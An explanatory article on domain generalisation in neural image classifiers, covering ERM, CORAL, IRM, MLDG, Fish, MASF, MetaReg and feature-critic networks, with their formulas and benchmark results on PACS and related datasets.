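# Learned auxiliary losses for making neural feature extractors robust to distribution shift

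## What is distribution shift, and what is a learned auxiliary loss?

Distribution shift is a difference between the distribution of a model's training data and the distribution of the data it is later used on. For example, the PACS dataset contains 9,991 images of the same seven categories (dogs, elephants, giraffes, guitars, horses, houses and people) as photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches. If an image classifier is trained on the first three styles and tested on the sketches, it encounters images with little colour or texture, and it makes mistakes if it relied on those features. Li, Yang and colleagues (2017) introduced PACS in *Deeper, Broader and Artier Domain Generalization* and ran this test with AlexNet, an early deep image network, which classified 54.1% of the sketches correctly. When they held out the photographs instead, it classified 87.7% correctly. In *In Search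 of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) ran the same tests with a larger network, ResNet-50, and reached 79.1% on sketches and 97.8% on photographs. The photograph scores probably overstate how well both networks handle distribution shift, because both had already been trained on photographs from ImageNet, a very large collection of labelled images.

Each style of picture in PACS is a domain, a set of data drawn from one distribution. *Domain Generalization through Meta-Learning* (Khoee, Yu and Feldt, 2024) describes a domain by $p(x)$, the probability of each input $x$, and $p(y \mid x)$, the probability of each label $y$ given that input. Moving from photographs to sketches changes $p(x)$ drastically but leaves $p(y \mid x)$ mostly unchanged, since a drawing of a giraffe is still labeled "giraffe". The domains available for training are the source domains, and the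 unseen one, here the sketches, is the target domain.

It helps to cut the network in two. A feature extractor $f_\theta$, with weights $\theta$, turns an image into a vector of numbers, its features. A classifier $g_\phi$, with weights $\phi$ and often only one layer deep, turns that vector into a probability for each label. The standard way to train both is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which pools all the source images and minimises the average error on them:

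$$\min_{\theta,\phi}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{n_i}\ell\Big(g_\phi\big(f_\theta(x^{(i)}_j)\big),\,y^{(i)}_j\Big)$$

Here $N$ is the number of source domains, $n_i$ is the number of images in domain $i$, and $n$ is the total number of images. The pair $(x^{(i)}_j, y^{(i)}_j)$ is the $j$-th image of domain $i$ with its label. The task loss $\ell$ is normally cross-entropy, which grows as the network gives the correct label a lower probability. Papers in this field also call the baseline "aggregation" or "Deep-All". Some average within each domain first, so that a large domain does not dominate a small one. ERM has proved hard to beat, but its formula does not distinguish a feature that would work on any drawing of a horse from one that only lowers the average error on these sources.

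Domain generalisation is the problem of training a network on source domains so that it works on a target domain from which no data are available during training. Domain adaptation is easier because the training procedure also gets inputs from the target domain, usually without labels, such as unlabelled sketches in PACS. Li and colleagues argue that the harder problem matters because target data can be scarce. More photographs are easy to collect, but a particular style of art may not contain enough examples to train on. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz are less convinced by such examples. They point out that someone who really needed to classify cartoons would label a small set of them, and they suggest medical images from different hospitals or driving in different cities as more realistic tests.

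PACS is a homogeneous problem because every domain has the same labels, so both the extractor and the classifier carry over to the target. In a heterogeneous problem, the target has its own labels. A classifier for traffic signs can't label flowers, for example, so only the extractor carries over. In *Feature-Critic Networks for Heterogeneous Domain Generalisation*, Yiying Li, Yang and colleagues (2019) train one shared extractor with a separate classifier for each source domain. They use labelled target data only after training and freezing the extractor, when they compute features for the target's training images and fit a simple classifier to those features. Engineers do much the same when they use features from a network pretrained on ImageNet, unchanged, for a new task.

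### Losses designed by hand

An auxiliary loss is an extra training loss added to the task loss, in this case to push the extractor towards features that survive the shift. Researchers have written many by hand. One of the simplest is CORAL, short for correlation alignment, which Sun and Saenko (2016), in *Deep CORAL*, turned into a loss for deep networks:

$$\ell_{\mathrm{CORAL}}=\frac{1}{4d^2}\,\lVert C_S-C_T\rVert_F^2$$

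$C_S$ is the covariance matrix of the $d$ features in a batch of source images, a $d \times d$ table of how much each feature varies and how each pair of features varies together. $C_T$ is the same table for the target. The squared Frobenius norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F^2$ sums the squared entries of their difference, so the loss is zero exactly when the two tables match.

Training minimises the classification loss plus $\lambda\,\ell_{\mathrm{CORAL}}$, where $\lambda$ sets the weight of alignment. Without the classification loss, the extractor could bring the CORAL loss to zero by mapping every image to the same point, which would make the classes indistinguishable. Sun and Saenko chose $\lambda$ so that the two terms were about the same size at the end of training. On Office, a dataset of office objects from three image sources, their loss raised average accuracy from 70.1% to 72.1%. This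 gain was modest, and it relied on having unlabelled target images during training to compute $C_T$. For domain generalisation, the covariances have to come from different source domains instead. The loss is still in use. *Unsupervised domain adaptation for radioisotope identification in gamma spectroscopy* (2026) gives the same formula with the same trade-off weight.

Two other hand-designed losses are common. *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues, 2015) uses adversarial domain confusion, which trains a second classifier to tell which domain a feature vector came from. It also trains the extractor to make that classifier fail, by reversing the sign of the classifier's gradient. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (IRM; Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) looks for features on which the same classifier is optimal in every source domain.

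Each of these losses makes an assumption about the shift. CORAL and domain confusion treat whatever distinguishes the domains as irrelevant to the labels. This assumption fails if, for example, one domain is mostly dogs and another mostly houses, because good features should then have different distributions in the two domains, and forcing those distributions to match destroys information. Ganin and colleagues also rely on an upper bound on target error, which is the sum of the source error, a measure of how well a classifier can tell the domains apart, terms for sample size and model complexity, and a term that is small only if a single classifier can do well on both domains. If no such classifier exists, the bound can't guarantee low target error, however well the features align.

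IRM instead assumes that some features keep a fixed relation to the label while others do not, and that the source domains differ enough to reveal the unstable ones. Arjovsky and colleagues give the example of a classifier that distinguishes cows from camels. If 80% of the cow pictures from one country show grass and 90% of those from another do, the difference suggests that grass is not part of what makes an animal a cow, but this information is lost when the pictures are pooled.

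Their small regression example shows how this differs from alignment. A cause $X_1$ has variance $\sigma^2$, the outcome $Y$ is $X_1$ plus noise of variance $\sigma^2$, and a by-product $X_2$ is $Y$ plus noise of variance 1. The domains differ in $\sigma^2$. Least squares on both variables gives $X_2$ the weight $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+1)$, which is 0.91 when $\sigma^2=10$ and 0.95 when $\sigma^2=20$. The fit therefore relies almost entirely on the by-product, and its weights change with the domain. A fit on $X_1$ alone has weight 1 in every domain. But the variance of $X_1$ differs between domains, so a loss that penalises differences in feature distributions would discourage the use of $X_1$, the only variable worth keeping.

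A loss can still fail when its assumption suits the shift. In Colored MNIST, a two-class digit task, the link between colour and label reverses in one of three domains, which is the kind of shift IRM is meant to handle. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tuned ERM and IRM on held-out data from the source domains, accuracy on the reversed domain was 10.0% for ERM and 10.1% for IRM, far below guessing. When they tuned on the target domain itself, which no real user could do, IRM reached 65.2% and ERM 30.0%.

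### Learning the loss

A learned auxiliary loss has its own parameters, which are fitted to data. The natural measure of success is whether training with the loss improves performance on a domain left out of training. Since the real target domain is unavailable, the shift is simulated by splitting the source domains into virtual training domains and virtual test domains.

The result is a bilevel problem, one optimisation nested inside another. IRM already has this shape. As *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) restates it, the upper level minimises the summed loss over the source domains, much as ERM does, while the lower level admits only classifiers that are optimal in all of them simultaneously. With a learned loss, the upper level chooses the loss itself. Hospedales, Antoniou and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-Learning in Neural Networks*, give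 a general form for such problems, which reads as follows for an auxiliary loss. The outer problem is

$$\omega^{*}=\arg\min_{\omega}\ \sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathcal{L}^{\mathrm{meta}}\big(\theta_k^{*}(\omega),\,\phi_k^{*}(\omega);\,D_k^{\mathrm{val}}\big)$$

and the inner problem, for each $k$, is

$$\big(\theta_k^{*}(\omega),\,\phi_k^{*}(\omega)\big)=\arg\min_{\theta,\phi}\ \mathcal{L}^{\mathrm{CE}}\big(\theta,\phi;\,D_k^{\mathrm{trn}}\big)+h_\omega\big(\theta;\,D_k^{\mathrm{trn}}\big)$$

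The index $k$ runs over $K$ splits of the source domains, with $D_k^{\mathrm{trn}}$ the virtual training domains of split $k$ and $D_k^{\mathrm{val}}$ its virtual test domains. $\mathcal{L}^{\mathrm{CE}}$ is the cross-entropy loss, and $h_\omega$ is the learned loss, a function with parameters $\omega$ that returns a single number. "$\arg\min$" means the value at which the expression is smallest, so $\theta_k^{*}(\omega)$ and $\phi_k^{*}(\omega)$ are the extractor and classifier weights produced by training on split $k$ when the learned loss has parameters $\omega$. The meta-loss $\mathcal{L}^{\mathrm{meta}}$ is the error of those weights on the virtual test domains, and $\omega^{*}$ is the best setting of $\omega$.

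The inner line is ordinary training with an extra penalty, and $\omega$ stays fixed throughout. The outer line compares settings of $\omega$ by how well the trained networks perform on domains left out of their training. The meta-loss does not include the learned loss, so a setting of $\omega$ can lower the meta-loss only by producing better features, not just by making the penalty small.

To improve $\omega$ by gradient descent, one needs the hypergradient, the derivative of the meta-loss with respect to $\omega$. Since $\omega$ affects the meta-loss only through the trained weights, the chain rule gives, for one split and leaving out the matching term for $\phi$,

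$$\frac{d\mathcal{L}^{\mathrm{meta}}}{d\omega}=\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}^{\mathrm{meta}}}{\partial\theta^{*}}\cdot\frac{d\theta^{*}}{d\omega}$$

The second factor takes the most computation. It measures how the result of a full training run changes when the loss changes slightly. Practical methods approximate it, often by replacing the full run with a single gradient step.

The simplest learned loss keeps the CORAL formula and learns only the regularisation strength $\lambda$, which Hospedales and colleagues include among the things $\omega$ can represent. At the other extreme, $h_\omega$ is a neural network, so nobody has to choose in advance which property of the features to penalise. This approach still assumes that the differences among the source domains resemble the difference between them and the target. PACS offers at most three source domains, which provide few examples of such differences.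 Hospedales and colleagues note that what a method learns across source tasks may not transfer to new ones, especially when there are few source tasks, a problem they call meta-overfitting.

Methods that follow this template differ in what the loss takes as input. In MetaReg, a 2018 method by Balaji and colleagues, the input is the network's weights. A penalty with one coefficient per weight doubles the number of parameters, which Li and colleagues gave as a reason for their feature-critic network to work on the features instead. A loss can also take predictions and labels, in which case it may replace cross-entropy altogether. The training schedule varies too. Some methods alternate between updating $\omega$ and updating the network during one run, while others fit $\omega$ beforehand and then hold it fixed. After training, developers can discard the loss, because its effect is already in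 the extractor, or keep it to train other networks or adjust a deployed network on unlabelled inputs.

### Datasets and the test protocol

Seven image datasets recur in this literature. The counts below come from DomainBed, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's test suite, except those for Visual Decathlon.

- Rotated MNIST: 70,000 handwritten digits in ten classes. The six domains are rotations from 0 to 75 degrees in steps of 15. Older versions rotate the same 1,000 digits for every domain, which Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz regard as leaking test data.
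- PACS: 9,991 images, seven classes, and four domains (photographs, art paintings, cartoons, sketches).
- VLCS: 10,729 photographs in five classes (bird, car, chair, dog, person). Its domains are four older photo collections, Caltech101, LabelMe, SUN09 and PASCAL VOC 2007. The shift is mild: Li and colleagues found an average drop of 10.0% from within-domain to cross-domain accuracy, against 20.2% on PACS.
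- OfficeHome: 15,588 images of 65 kinds of everyday object. The domains are art, clip art, product pictures and ordinary photographs. The product pictures, as the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes, have no background.
- TerraIncognita: 24,788 photographs of wild animals in ten classes, with four camera locations as domains. Beery, Van Horn and Perona drew the original collection from twenty automatic cameras for *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018), and found that classifiers did poorly at new locations. *WildIng* (2026) places the cameras in the southwestern United States and lists the difficulties: dark night images, motion blur, vegetation in the way, and animals very close to the lens.
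- DomainNet: 586,575 images in 345 classes, by far the largest of the DomainBed sets. The six domains are clip art, infographics, paintings, quick drawings, photographs and sketches.
- Visual Decathlon: ten existing datasets, from aircraft to handwritten characters, which Rebuffi, Bilen and Vedaldi combined in *Learning multiple visual domains with residual adapters* (2017). Its score gives extra credit for cutting errors that are already rare. The feature-critic paper uses it as a heterogeneous test, with the six larger datasets as sources and the four smaller ones (aircraft, textures, flowers, human actions) as targets.

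Visual Decathlon has that fixed division. The others usually use leave-one-domain-out evaluation, where a model is trained on all domains except one and tested on that one, and the process is repeated for each domain. PACS has four domains, so it needs four separate training runs, and the reported figure is the mean of the four accuracies. This mean can hide large differences between domains. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's 85.7% for ERM on PACS, for example, includes 97.8% on photographs and 77.9% on cartoons.

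Simulated shift also holds out a domain, but within a single training run. If sketches are the target, a learned-loss method still has photographs, paintings and cartoons, and at each step it can train on two of them and compute the meta-loss on the third. It must not use the sketches for any of this, or for choosing settings such as the learning rate or $\lambda$. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz complain that some researchers don't report how they chose those settings, so those researchers may have used the test domain.

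## How can training domains be used to imitate an unseen one?

Holding out a source domain during training can help even without a learned loss. Li, Yang and colleagues (2018) showed this in *Learning to Generalize* with Meta-Learning Domain Generalization (MLDG), a training procedure whose only loss is cross-entropy. It adapts MAML, a 2017 method that prepares a network to learn a new task from a few examples in a few gradient steps. Domain generalisation offers no target examples to adapt to, so MLDG instead aims to make a gradient step that lowers the error on some source domains also lower it on the others.

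### One training episode

With sketches as the target again, MLDG repeats the following episode thousands of times on the other three PACS domains.

1. Pick one source domain at random as the virtual test domain, say cartoons. Photographs and paintings become the virtual training domains. Draw a batch of images from each.
2. Compute the error $F(\theta)$ on the photographs and paintings, where $\theta$ stands for all the network's weights, extractor and classifier together. Take a trial step to $\theta'=\theta-\alpha\nabla F(\theta)$.
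3. Measure the error on the cartoons at the trial weights, $G(\theta')$.
4. Discard the trial weights, go back to $\theta$, and take a real step from there that reduces both $F(\theta)$ and $G(\theta')$.

The whole procedure amounts to gradient descent on

$$\min_\theta\ F(\theta)+\beta\,G\big(\theta-\alpha\nabla F(\theta)\big)$$

where $\beta$ sets how much the virtual test error counts. If $\alpha=0$ there is no trial step, and the objective is just the sum of the errors on all three domains, much like ERM. Anything MLDG adds beyond that must come from measuring $G$ after the step instead of before it.

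The real step is expensive because $\theta$ affects $G$ in two ways, directly and through the gradient $\nabla F(\theta)$. By the chain rule, the gradient of the objective is

$$\nabla F(\theta)+\beta\,\big(I-\alpha\nabla^2F(\theta)\big)\,\nabla G(\theta')$$

in which $I$ is the identity matrix and $\nabla^2F$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $F$. Li, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Sequential Learning for Domain Generalization*, timed 3,000 training iterations on PACS with ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50. Training on the pooled data took 11 minutes and MLDG took 50.

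### Why the trial step rewards agreement

For a small $\alpha$, a first-order Taylor expansion approximates the virtual test error after the trial step:

$$G\big(\theta-\alpha\nabla F(\theta)\big)\approx G(\theta)-\alpha\,\nabla G(\theta)\cdot\nabla F(\theta)$$

Substituting this into the objective gives

$$F(\theta)+\beta\,G(\theta)-\alpha\beta\,\nabla F(\theta)\cdot\nabla G(\theta)$$

The first two terms are the errors on the two sets of domains. The third contains the dot product of their gradients, which is positive when a step that reduces one error also reduces the other, and negative when it increases the other. Because the dot product is subtracted, minimising the objective favours weights at which the two gradients point in similar directions.

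For example, suppose a network has a single weight $\theta=0$, with $\alpha=0.1$ and $F=\tfrac12(\theta-1)^2$. The gradient of $F$ at 0 is $-1$, so the trial step moves the weight to $\theta'=0.1$.

- If $G=\tfrac12(\theta-3)^2$, its gradient at 0 is $-3$ and the product of the gradients is $+3$. The trial step lowers $G$ from 4.5 to 4.205. The expansion predicts $4.5-0.1\times3=4.2$.
- If $G=\tfrac12(\theta+1)^2$, its gradient at 0 is $+1$ and the product is $-1$. The trial step raises $G$ from 0.5 to 0.605, against a prediction of 0.6.

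The leftover 0.005 is the second-order term that the expansion drops.

Training can do little about a conflict when the model has only one weight. In the second case, $F+G$ is smallest at $\theta=0$, and the full MLDG objective with $\beta=1$ moves the minimum only to about $\theta=0.006$. A real network has millions of weights and can reach a similar training error in many ways. If relying more on fur texture lowers the error on photographs but raises it on cartoons, while relying more on outlines lowers both, the third term pushes the network towards outlines. This helps on sketches only if what works across the source domains also works there.

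On PACS with AlexNet, Li and colleagues report an average accuracy of 67.24% for pooled training and 70.01% for MLDG. The largest gain was on sketches, from 53.08% to 58.96%. With $\alpha=0$ the average was 67.93%, so about three quarters of the improvement came from the trial step. Applying MLDG only to AlexNet's final fully connected layers gave 68.89%, which suggests that the earlier layers benefit too. Li and colleagues give no spread over repeated runs, so differences of a point or less are hard to interpret.

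The derivation makes the gradient-agreement interpretation look more secure than it is. The dot product depends on the lengths of the gradients as well as the angle between them, so Li and colleagues also tried a variant that rewards only the cosine of the angle. It reached 68.43%, better than pooled training but well short of MLDG. On PACS, they set $\alpha$ to 0.0005 and $\beta$ to 1, which makes the coefficient on the dot product tiny, so it is a little surprising that this term would add two points.

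Some independent evidence suggests that MLDG changes the features in the intended direction. In their 2020 paper, Li and colleagues attached a second classifier to the network and trained it to recognise which photo collection in VLCS an image came from. After they switched to training on object categories, this classifier's loss was higher with MLDG than with pooled training, so the features carried less information about the domain. MLDG also works outside image recognition. Li and colleagues trained a controller to balance a pole on a moving cart and tested it on unseen pole lengths. MLDG averaged a return of 165 out of a maximum of 200. Training on all the source lengths together averaged 97, but its results varied widely between repeats.

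### Matching gradients directly

If agreement between gradients is what helps, one can write it into the loss and skip the episodes. Shi, Seely and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Matching for Domain Generalization*, did so with an auxiliary loss for $S$ source domains:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ERM}}(\theta)-\gamma\,\frac{2}{S(S-1)}\sum_{i<j}G_i\cdot G_j$$

$G_i$ is the gradient of the error on domain $i$, the sum averages over all pairs of domains, and $\gamma$ sets the strength. Like CORAL, this loss has no learned parts and is a hand-designed guess about what stays the same under a shift, but it compares gradients instead of feature statistics.

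A linear classifier on four yes-or-no features illustrates the effect of the gradient term. The first feature predicts the label with 93% accuracy in every domain. The second reaches 97% in one training domain and at most 57% elsewhere, and the third follows the same pattern for the other training domain. ERM relies mostly on the second and third, scoring 97% in training and 57% on the test domain. With the gradient term, the classifier gives the most weight to the first feature and scores 93% on both.

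Differentiating a dot product of gradients again requires second derivatives. Shi and colleagues avoid them with an algorithm called Fish. It copies the weights, takes one ordinary gradient step on each source domain in random order, and then moves the original weights part of the way towards the copy. Nothing in this procedure computes a dot product, but the order of the steps brings one in. Take two domains with gradients $g_1$ and $g_2$ and second-derivative matrices $H_1$ and $H_2$. After a step on domain 1, the gradient on domain 2 is no longer $g_2$ but approximately $g_2-\alpha H_2g_1$. In the opposite order, the second gradient is approximately $g_1-\alpha H_1g_2$. Averaged over the two orders, the sum of the two gradients in a pass is

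$$g_1+g_2-\frac{\alpha}{2}\big(H_2g_1+H_1g_2\big)=g_1+g_2-\frac{\alpha}{2}\nabla(g_1\cdot g_2)$$

The weights move against this sum, so each update is an ordinary gradient step plus a small step that increases $g_1\cdot g_2$. Li and colleagues had reached almost the same algorithm in 2020 by simplifying a version of MLDG that goes through the source domains one after another. Their simplified algorithm took 11 minutes in their timing test, about as long as pooled training. With ResNet-18, it averaged 81.4% on PACS, compared with 80.7% for MLDG and 79.1% for pooled training.

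Fish outperforms ERM most clearly when a misleading feature changes from one domain to the next and the number of domains is moderate. Shi and colleagues built a dataset of squares and ovals in which each domain has its own colour for each shape, but colour no longer indicates shape in the test images. With 10 domains, Fish classified 100% of the test shapes correctly, while ERM classified 50% correctly, which is no better than chance. When they mixed the domains at random before forming the batches, Fish also fell to 50%. The benefit therefore came from comparing domains, not just from taking several small steps before each update. ERM caught up once there were about 40 domains, because memorising so many colours was no longer the easier solution.

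The results on more realistic data are mixed. On PACS, Fish and ERM both scored 85.5% in that comparison, and over the seven DomainBed datasets Fish averaged 67.1% and ERM 67.0%. The differences were larger, in both directions, on WILDS, a collection of datasets with shifts that occur in actual use. For online comments, the lowest accuracy for any demographic group rose from 58.1% with ERM to 72.8% with Fish. For animal photographs from 324 camera locations, Fish had an F1 score of 22.0, compared with the benchmark's own ERM figure of 31.0. Shi and colleagues attribute this to the large number of domains. The experiments with coloured shapes used at most 50 domains, so they cannot test that explanation.

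It is also unclear how well Fish aligns gradients in practice. Shi and colleagues tracked the normalised dot product between domains' gradients on the coloured shapes and saw it rise during training with Fish but not with ERM. In *Domain Generalization via Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching*, Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) instead measured the angle between Fish's update and each domain's gradient on Colored MNIST and PACS. These angles fluctuated considerably and were less correlated across domains than under ERM. Do and colleagues attribute this to Fish visiting domains one after another, which can pull each update away from the direction the domains share when the shift is large.

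The two findings are compatible because the derivation above holds on average over the orders and for small steps, and a single pass at a practical step size may look quite different. Fluctuation also does not necessarily reduce accuracy. In the same paper, Fish beat ERM on Colored MNIST, 61.8% to 57.8%, and lost on PACS, 85.8% to 86.7%. Do and colleagues were also arguing for their own method, which updates a separate copy of the network on each domain and then combines the updates. It reached 88.4% on PACS, but they chose settings for all the methods using data from the target domain.

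### Adding hand-designed losses to the simulation

MLDG computes cross-entropy on the virtual test domain, but the trial step works with other losses too. Dou, Castro and colleagues (2019) introduced MASF in *Domain Generalization via Model-Agnostic Learning of Semantic Features*. It keeps MLDG's episodes and computes two hand-designed losses at the trial weights.

The first loss compares how the network confuses classes in different domains. For each domain, the method averages the features of all the dog images and passes the average through the classifier to get a set of probabilities, such as mostly dog, some horse and very little house. It does the same for every class, and the loss penalises differences between the virtual training and virtual test domains, because a dog should resemble a horse more than a house in any style of picture. The second is a triplet loss, which requires an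 image to lie closer to another image of its class than to an image of a different class, by a fixed margin and regardless of domain. A small network computes the distances. It learns its weights by minimising the triplet loss itself, so neither loss is adjusted according to how well training with it turned out.

Dou and colleagues trained AlexNet on PACS with and without each ingredient. The average accuracies, in per cent, were:

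| | Ordinary training | Simulated shift |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy only | 71.70 | 72.52 |
| Both designed losses added | 73.88 | 75.21 |

Simulated shift raised accuracy by 0.8 points with cross-entropy alone and by 1.3 points with the designed losses. The designed losses raised it by 2.2 points in ordinary training and by 2.7 points with simulated shift. The two gains roughly add up, and here the losses contributed more. On sketches, simulated shift alone reduced accuracy from 61.13% to 59.89%, while combining it with the designed losses raised accuracy to 67.33%. The top right figure is for the paper's own version of MLDG, and its advantage over pooled training is less than a third of what MLDG's inventors reported.

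### From simulated shift to a learned penalty

In all of these methods, a person chose the loss and the held-out domain served only to train the network. Balaji, Sankaranarayanan and Chellappa, in *MetaReg*, used the held-out domain to train the loss as well. Their learned loss is a weighted sum of the absolute sizes of the classifier's weights:

$$R_\phi(\theta)=\sum_i\phi_i\,\lvert\theta_i\rvert$$

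In their notation, $\theta$ covers only the classifier's weights, and the coefficients $\phi$ are the learned parameters, written $\omega$ in the general bilevel problem. If every $\phi_i$ had the same positive value, this would be the L1 penalty, which shrinks all weights towards zero.

Training has three stages. First, Balaji and colleagues train a feature extractor on all the source domains and freeze it, though their pseudocode shows it still updating during the second stage. The second stage learns the penalty. Each source domain gets a classifier of its own, which trains on that domain alone without any penalty, so that it picks up the domain's peculiarities. Alongside this training, the procedure repeats an episode:

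1. Pick two different source domains, $a$ and $b$, and copy the current classifier of domain $a$.
2. Train the copy for $l$ gradient steps on images from $a$, using cross-entropy plus the penalty $R_\phi$.
3. Measure the plain cross-entropy of the result on images from $b$. This is the meta-loss.
4. Change $\phi$ by one gradient step so as to reduce the meta-loss, and discard the copy.

The third stage keeps $\phi$ fixed and trains a single new classifier from scratch on all the source domains with the penalty applied.

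Step 4 needs the hypergradient, and MetaReg obtains it by unrolling, which means differentiating through the training steps themselves. With a single step of size $\alpha$, the calculation fits on two lines. Write $L_a$ and $L_b$ for the cross-entropy on the two domains:

$$\theta_i'=\theta_i-\alpha\Big(\frac{\partial L_a}{\partial\theta_i}+\phi_i\,\mathrm{sign}(\theta_i)\Big)$$

$$\frac{\partial L_b}{\partial\phi_i}=\frac{\partial L_b}{\partial\theta_i'}\cdot\frac{\partial\theta_i'}{\partial\phi_i}=-\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\theta_i)\,\frac{\partial L_b}{\partial\theta_i'}$$

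Suppose $\theta_i=0.5$ and $\alpha=0.1$, and the error on domain $b$ rises with this weight at a slope of 2. The hypergradient is then $-0.2$, and a descent step of size 0.1 raises $\phi_i$ by 0.02. The penalty will now push the weight harder towards zero, because the weight increases the error on $b$, even though it helped or did no harm on $a$. With a slope of $-2$, $\phi_i$ would fall by 0.02.

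For $l$ steps, each step depends on $\phi$ both directly and through the weights that the previous step produced. If $J_t$ is the matrix of derivatives of the weights after step $t$ with respect to $\phi$, it starts at zero and follows

$$J_t=\big(I-\alpha\nabla^2L_a\big)J_{t-1}-\alpha\,\mathrm{diag}\big(\mathrm{sign}(\theta^{(t-1)})\big)$$

where $\theta^{(t-1)}$ holds the weights before that step, the second derivatives are taken there, and $\mathrm{diag}$ places the signs on the diagonal of a matrix. Software does not have to build $J_t$. It can store the $l$ steps and work backwards from the meta-loss, at a cost in memory that grows with $l$. This is why Balaji and colleagues restrict the penalty to the classifier, which is much shallower than the extractor. In the timing test by Li and colleagues, MetaReg took 20 minutes to MLDG's 50.

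A positive $\phi_i$ pushes the corresponding weight towards zero, and a negative one pushes it away. Balaji and colleagues call this a learnable form of weight decay, and their histograms of the trained classifier's weights show both effects, with a sharp peak at zero and a wider spread than without the penalty. Because the features are already fixed, the penalty can only change which of them the classifier relies on. Negative coefficients carry some risk because the penalty then falls without limit as the weight grows in magnitude, so only the cross-entropy and the end of training limit its size.

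The short episodes differ from the final training in their starting point and number of domains. Each episode starts from a partly trained classifier, whereas the final classifier starts from scratch. Balaji and colleagues address this with a replay memory that periodically returns to early stages of the domain classifiers' training. In the reviews on NIPS's *MetaReg* page (2018), one reviewer noted that the penalty is learned from classifiers trained on one domain but then applied to a classifier trained on all of them. That classifier sees more varied data and may need a weaker or different penalty. A second reviewer suggested training each copy on all domains but one, which is how MLDG forms its episodes, but the published algorithm still uses pairs of domains.

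### MetaReg's results and the later figures

Balaji and colleagues report that applying the penalty to AlexNet's last three layers raised average accuracy on PACS from 69.28% with pooled training to 72.62%, with gains of between 2.6 and 4.2 points on each of the four targets. With the photograph-trained ResNets, they applied it only to the final layer, and average accuracy rose less, from 79.9% to 81.7% with ResNet-18 and from 82.6% to 83.6% with ResNet-50. They also classified Amazon product reviews as positive or negative, training on three of four product categories (books, DVDs, electronics and kitchen appliances) and testing on the fourth. Average accuracy rose from 80.7% to 81.2%, an increase about as large as the reported variation between runs.

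Their further tests indicate that learning the penalty matters more than its form. With paintings as the target and ResNet-18 as the network, pooled training scored 79.9%, and adding an L1 penalty with every coefficient set to 1 scored 79.7%. Learning the coefficients raised accuracy to 83.7%. Learned coefficients on the squared weights gave 83.2%, and a small neural network taking the weights as input gave 83.3%. A penalty learned from only a tenth of the images, then kept fixed while training on the rest, still gave 82.9%. Penalizing more layers also helped. With AlexNet and cartoons as the target, accuracy rose from 66.12% without a penalty to 67.31% with one on the last layer and 70.10% with one on the last two. Including a third layer added only another quarter of a point.

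Later papers give lower figures for MetaReg on PACS. In *Learning to Balance Specificity and Invariance for In and Out of Domain*, Chattopadhyay, Balaji and Hoffman (2020) list 69.9% with AlexNet and explain that the official division of PACS into training and validation images changed after MetaReg appeared. Balaji is also MetaReg's first author, so the paper is probably not hostile to the method. Li and colleagues add that MetaReg's experiments departed slightly from the official protocol and that its pooled baseline is hard to reproduce. They reran the method under the official protocol. The ResNet-18 figures in the two papers agree to the decimal on every target, so they appear to come from a single rerun.

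| Test | Pooled training | MetaReg | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS, AlexNet | 69.28 | 72.62 | Balaji and colleagues |
| PACS, AlexNet, later split | 68.7 | 69.9 | Chattopadhyay and colleagues |
| PACS, ResNet-18 | 79.9 | 81.7 | Balaji and colleagues |
| PACS, ResNet-18, official protocol | 79.1 | 80.4 | Li and colleagues |
| VLCS, precomputed features | 71.2 | 70.4 | Li and colleagues |
| DomainNet, AlexNet | 27.97 | 28.45 | Chattopadhyay and colleagues |
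| DomainNet, ResNet-18 | 38.25 | 38.57 | Chattopadhyay and colleagues |
| DomainNet, ResNet-50 | 44.00 | 43.62 | Chattopadhyay and colleagues |

A harder split would lower the baseline and MetaReg scores about equally. That is roughly what happened with ResNet-18, where the gain fell from 1.8 points to 1.3. With AlexNet, the baseline fell by 0.6 points and MetaReg by 2.7, cutting the gain from 3.3 points to 1.2. The new split alone doesn't explain that difference. On DomainNet, MetaReg is compared with networks trained by the same optimiser, plain stochastic gradient descent, because Chattopadhyay and colleagues could not get MetaReg to train with the more common Adam. Pooled training with Adam reached 28.60% with AlexNet, slightly above MetaReg.

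The baselines vary by more than most of these gains. For AlexNet trained on pooled source domains from PACS, the MLDG, MetaReg and MASF papers report accuracies of 67.24%, 69.28% and 71.70%, respectively. The MASF paper's baseline, which uses no simulated shift or auxiliary loss, is higher than the 70.01% that the MLDG paper reports for MLDG.

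## How does a feature-critic network learn a loss for the feature extractor?

MetaReg penalises only the classifier, so it leaves the features unchanged and does not help with a target domain that has its own labels. Li and colleagues (2019) instead applied a learned loss to the feature extractor. This loss is a small neural network, the feature critic, that takes the features of a batch of images and returns one non-negative number. During training, this number is added to the cross-entropy loss.

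### What the critic takes as input

Suppose a batch holds $M$ images from one source domain and the extractor gives each image $H$ features. Stacking these as rows gives an $M \times H$ matrix $F$, which is the critic's only input. It receives no labels and no features from any other domain. Li and colleagues propose two designs. The averaged critic applies a small network to each row and takes the mean:

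$$h_\omega(F)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\mathrm{softplus}\big(\mathrm{MLP}_\omega(F_i)\big)$$

$F_i$ is the feature vector of image $i$, and MLP stands for multilayer perceptron, a stack of fully connected layers. The function $\mathrm{softplus}(z)=\ln(1+e^z)$ turns any number into a positive one. The averaged critic in effect assigns a value to every possible feature vector, and training pushes each image's features toward lower values. These values are assigned the same way for horses and houses, and for photographs and paintings, so separating the classes still depends on the cross-entropy.

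The covariance critic first summarises the whole batch in a table:

$$h_\omega(F)=\mathrm{softplus}\big(\mathrm{MLP}_\omega(\mathrm{Flatten}(F^{\top}F))\big)$$

Each entry of the $H \times H$ matrix $F^{\top}F$ is the product of two features, summed over the images. Strictly, this matrix is a covariance only if the features average zero. "Flatten" lays its entries out in one row. The covariance critic applies a learned function to the matrix of a single domain, whereas CORAL compares similar matrices from two domains using a fixed formula.

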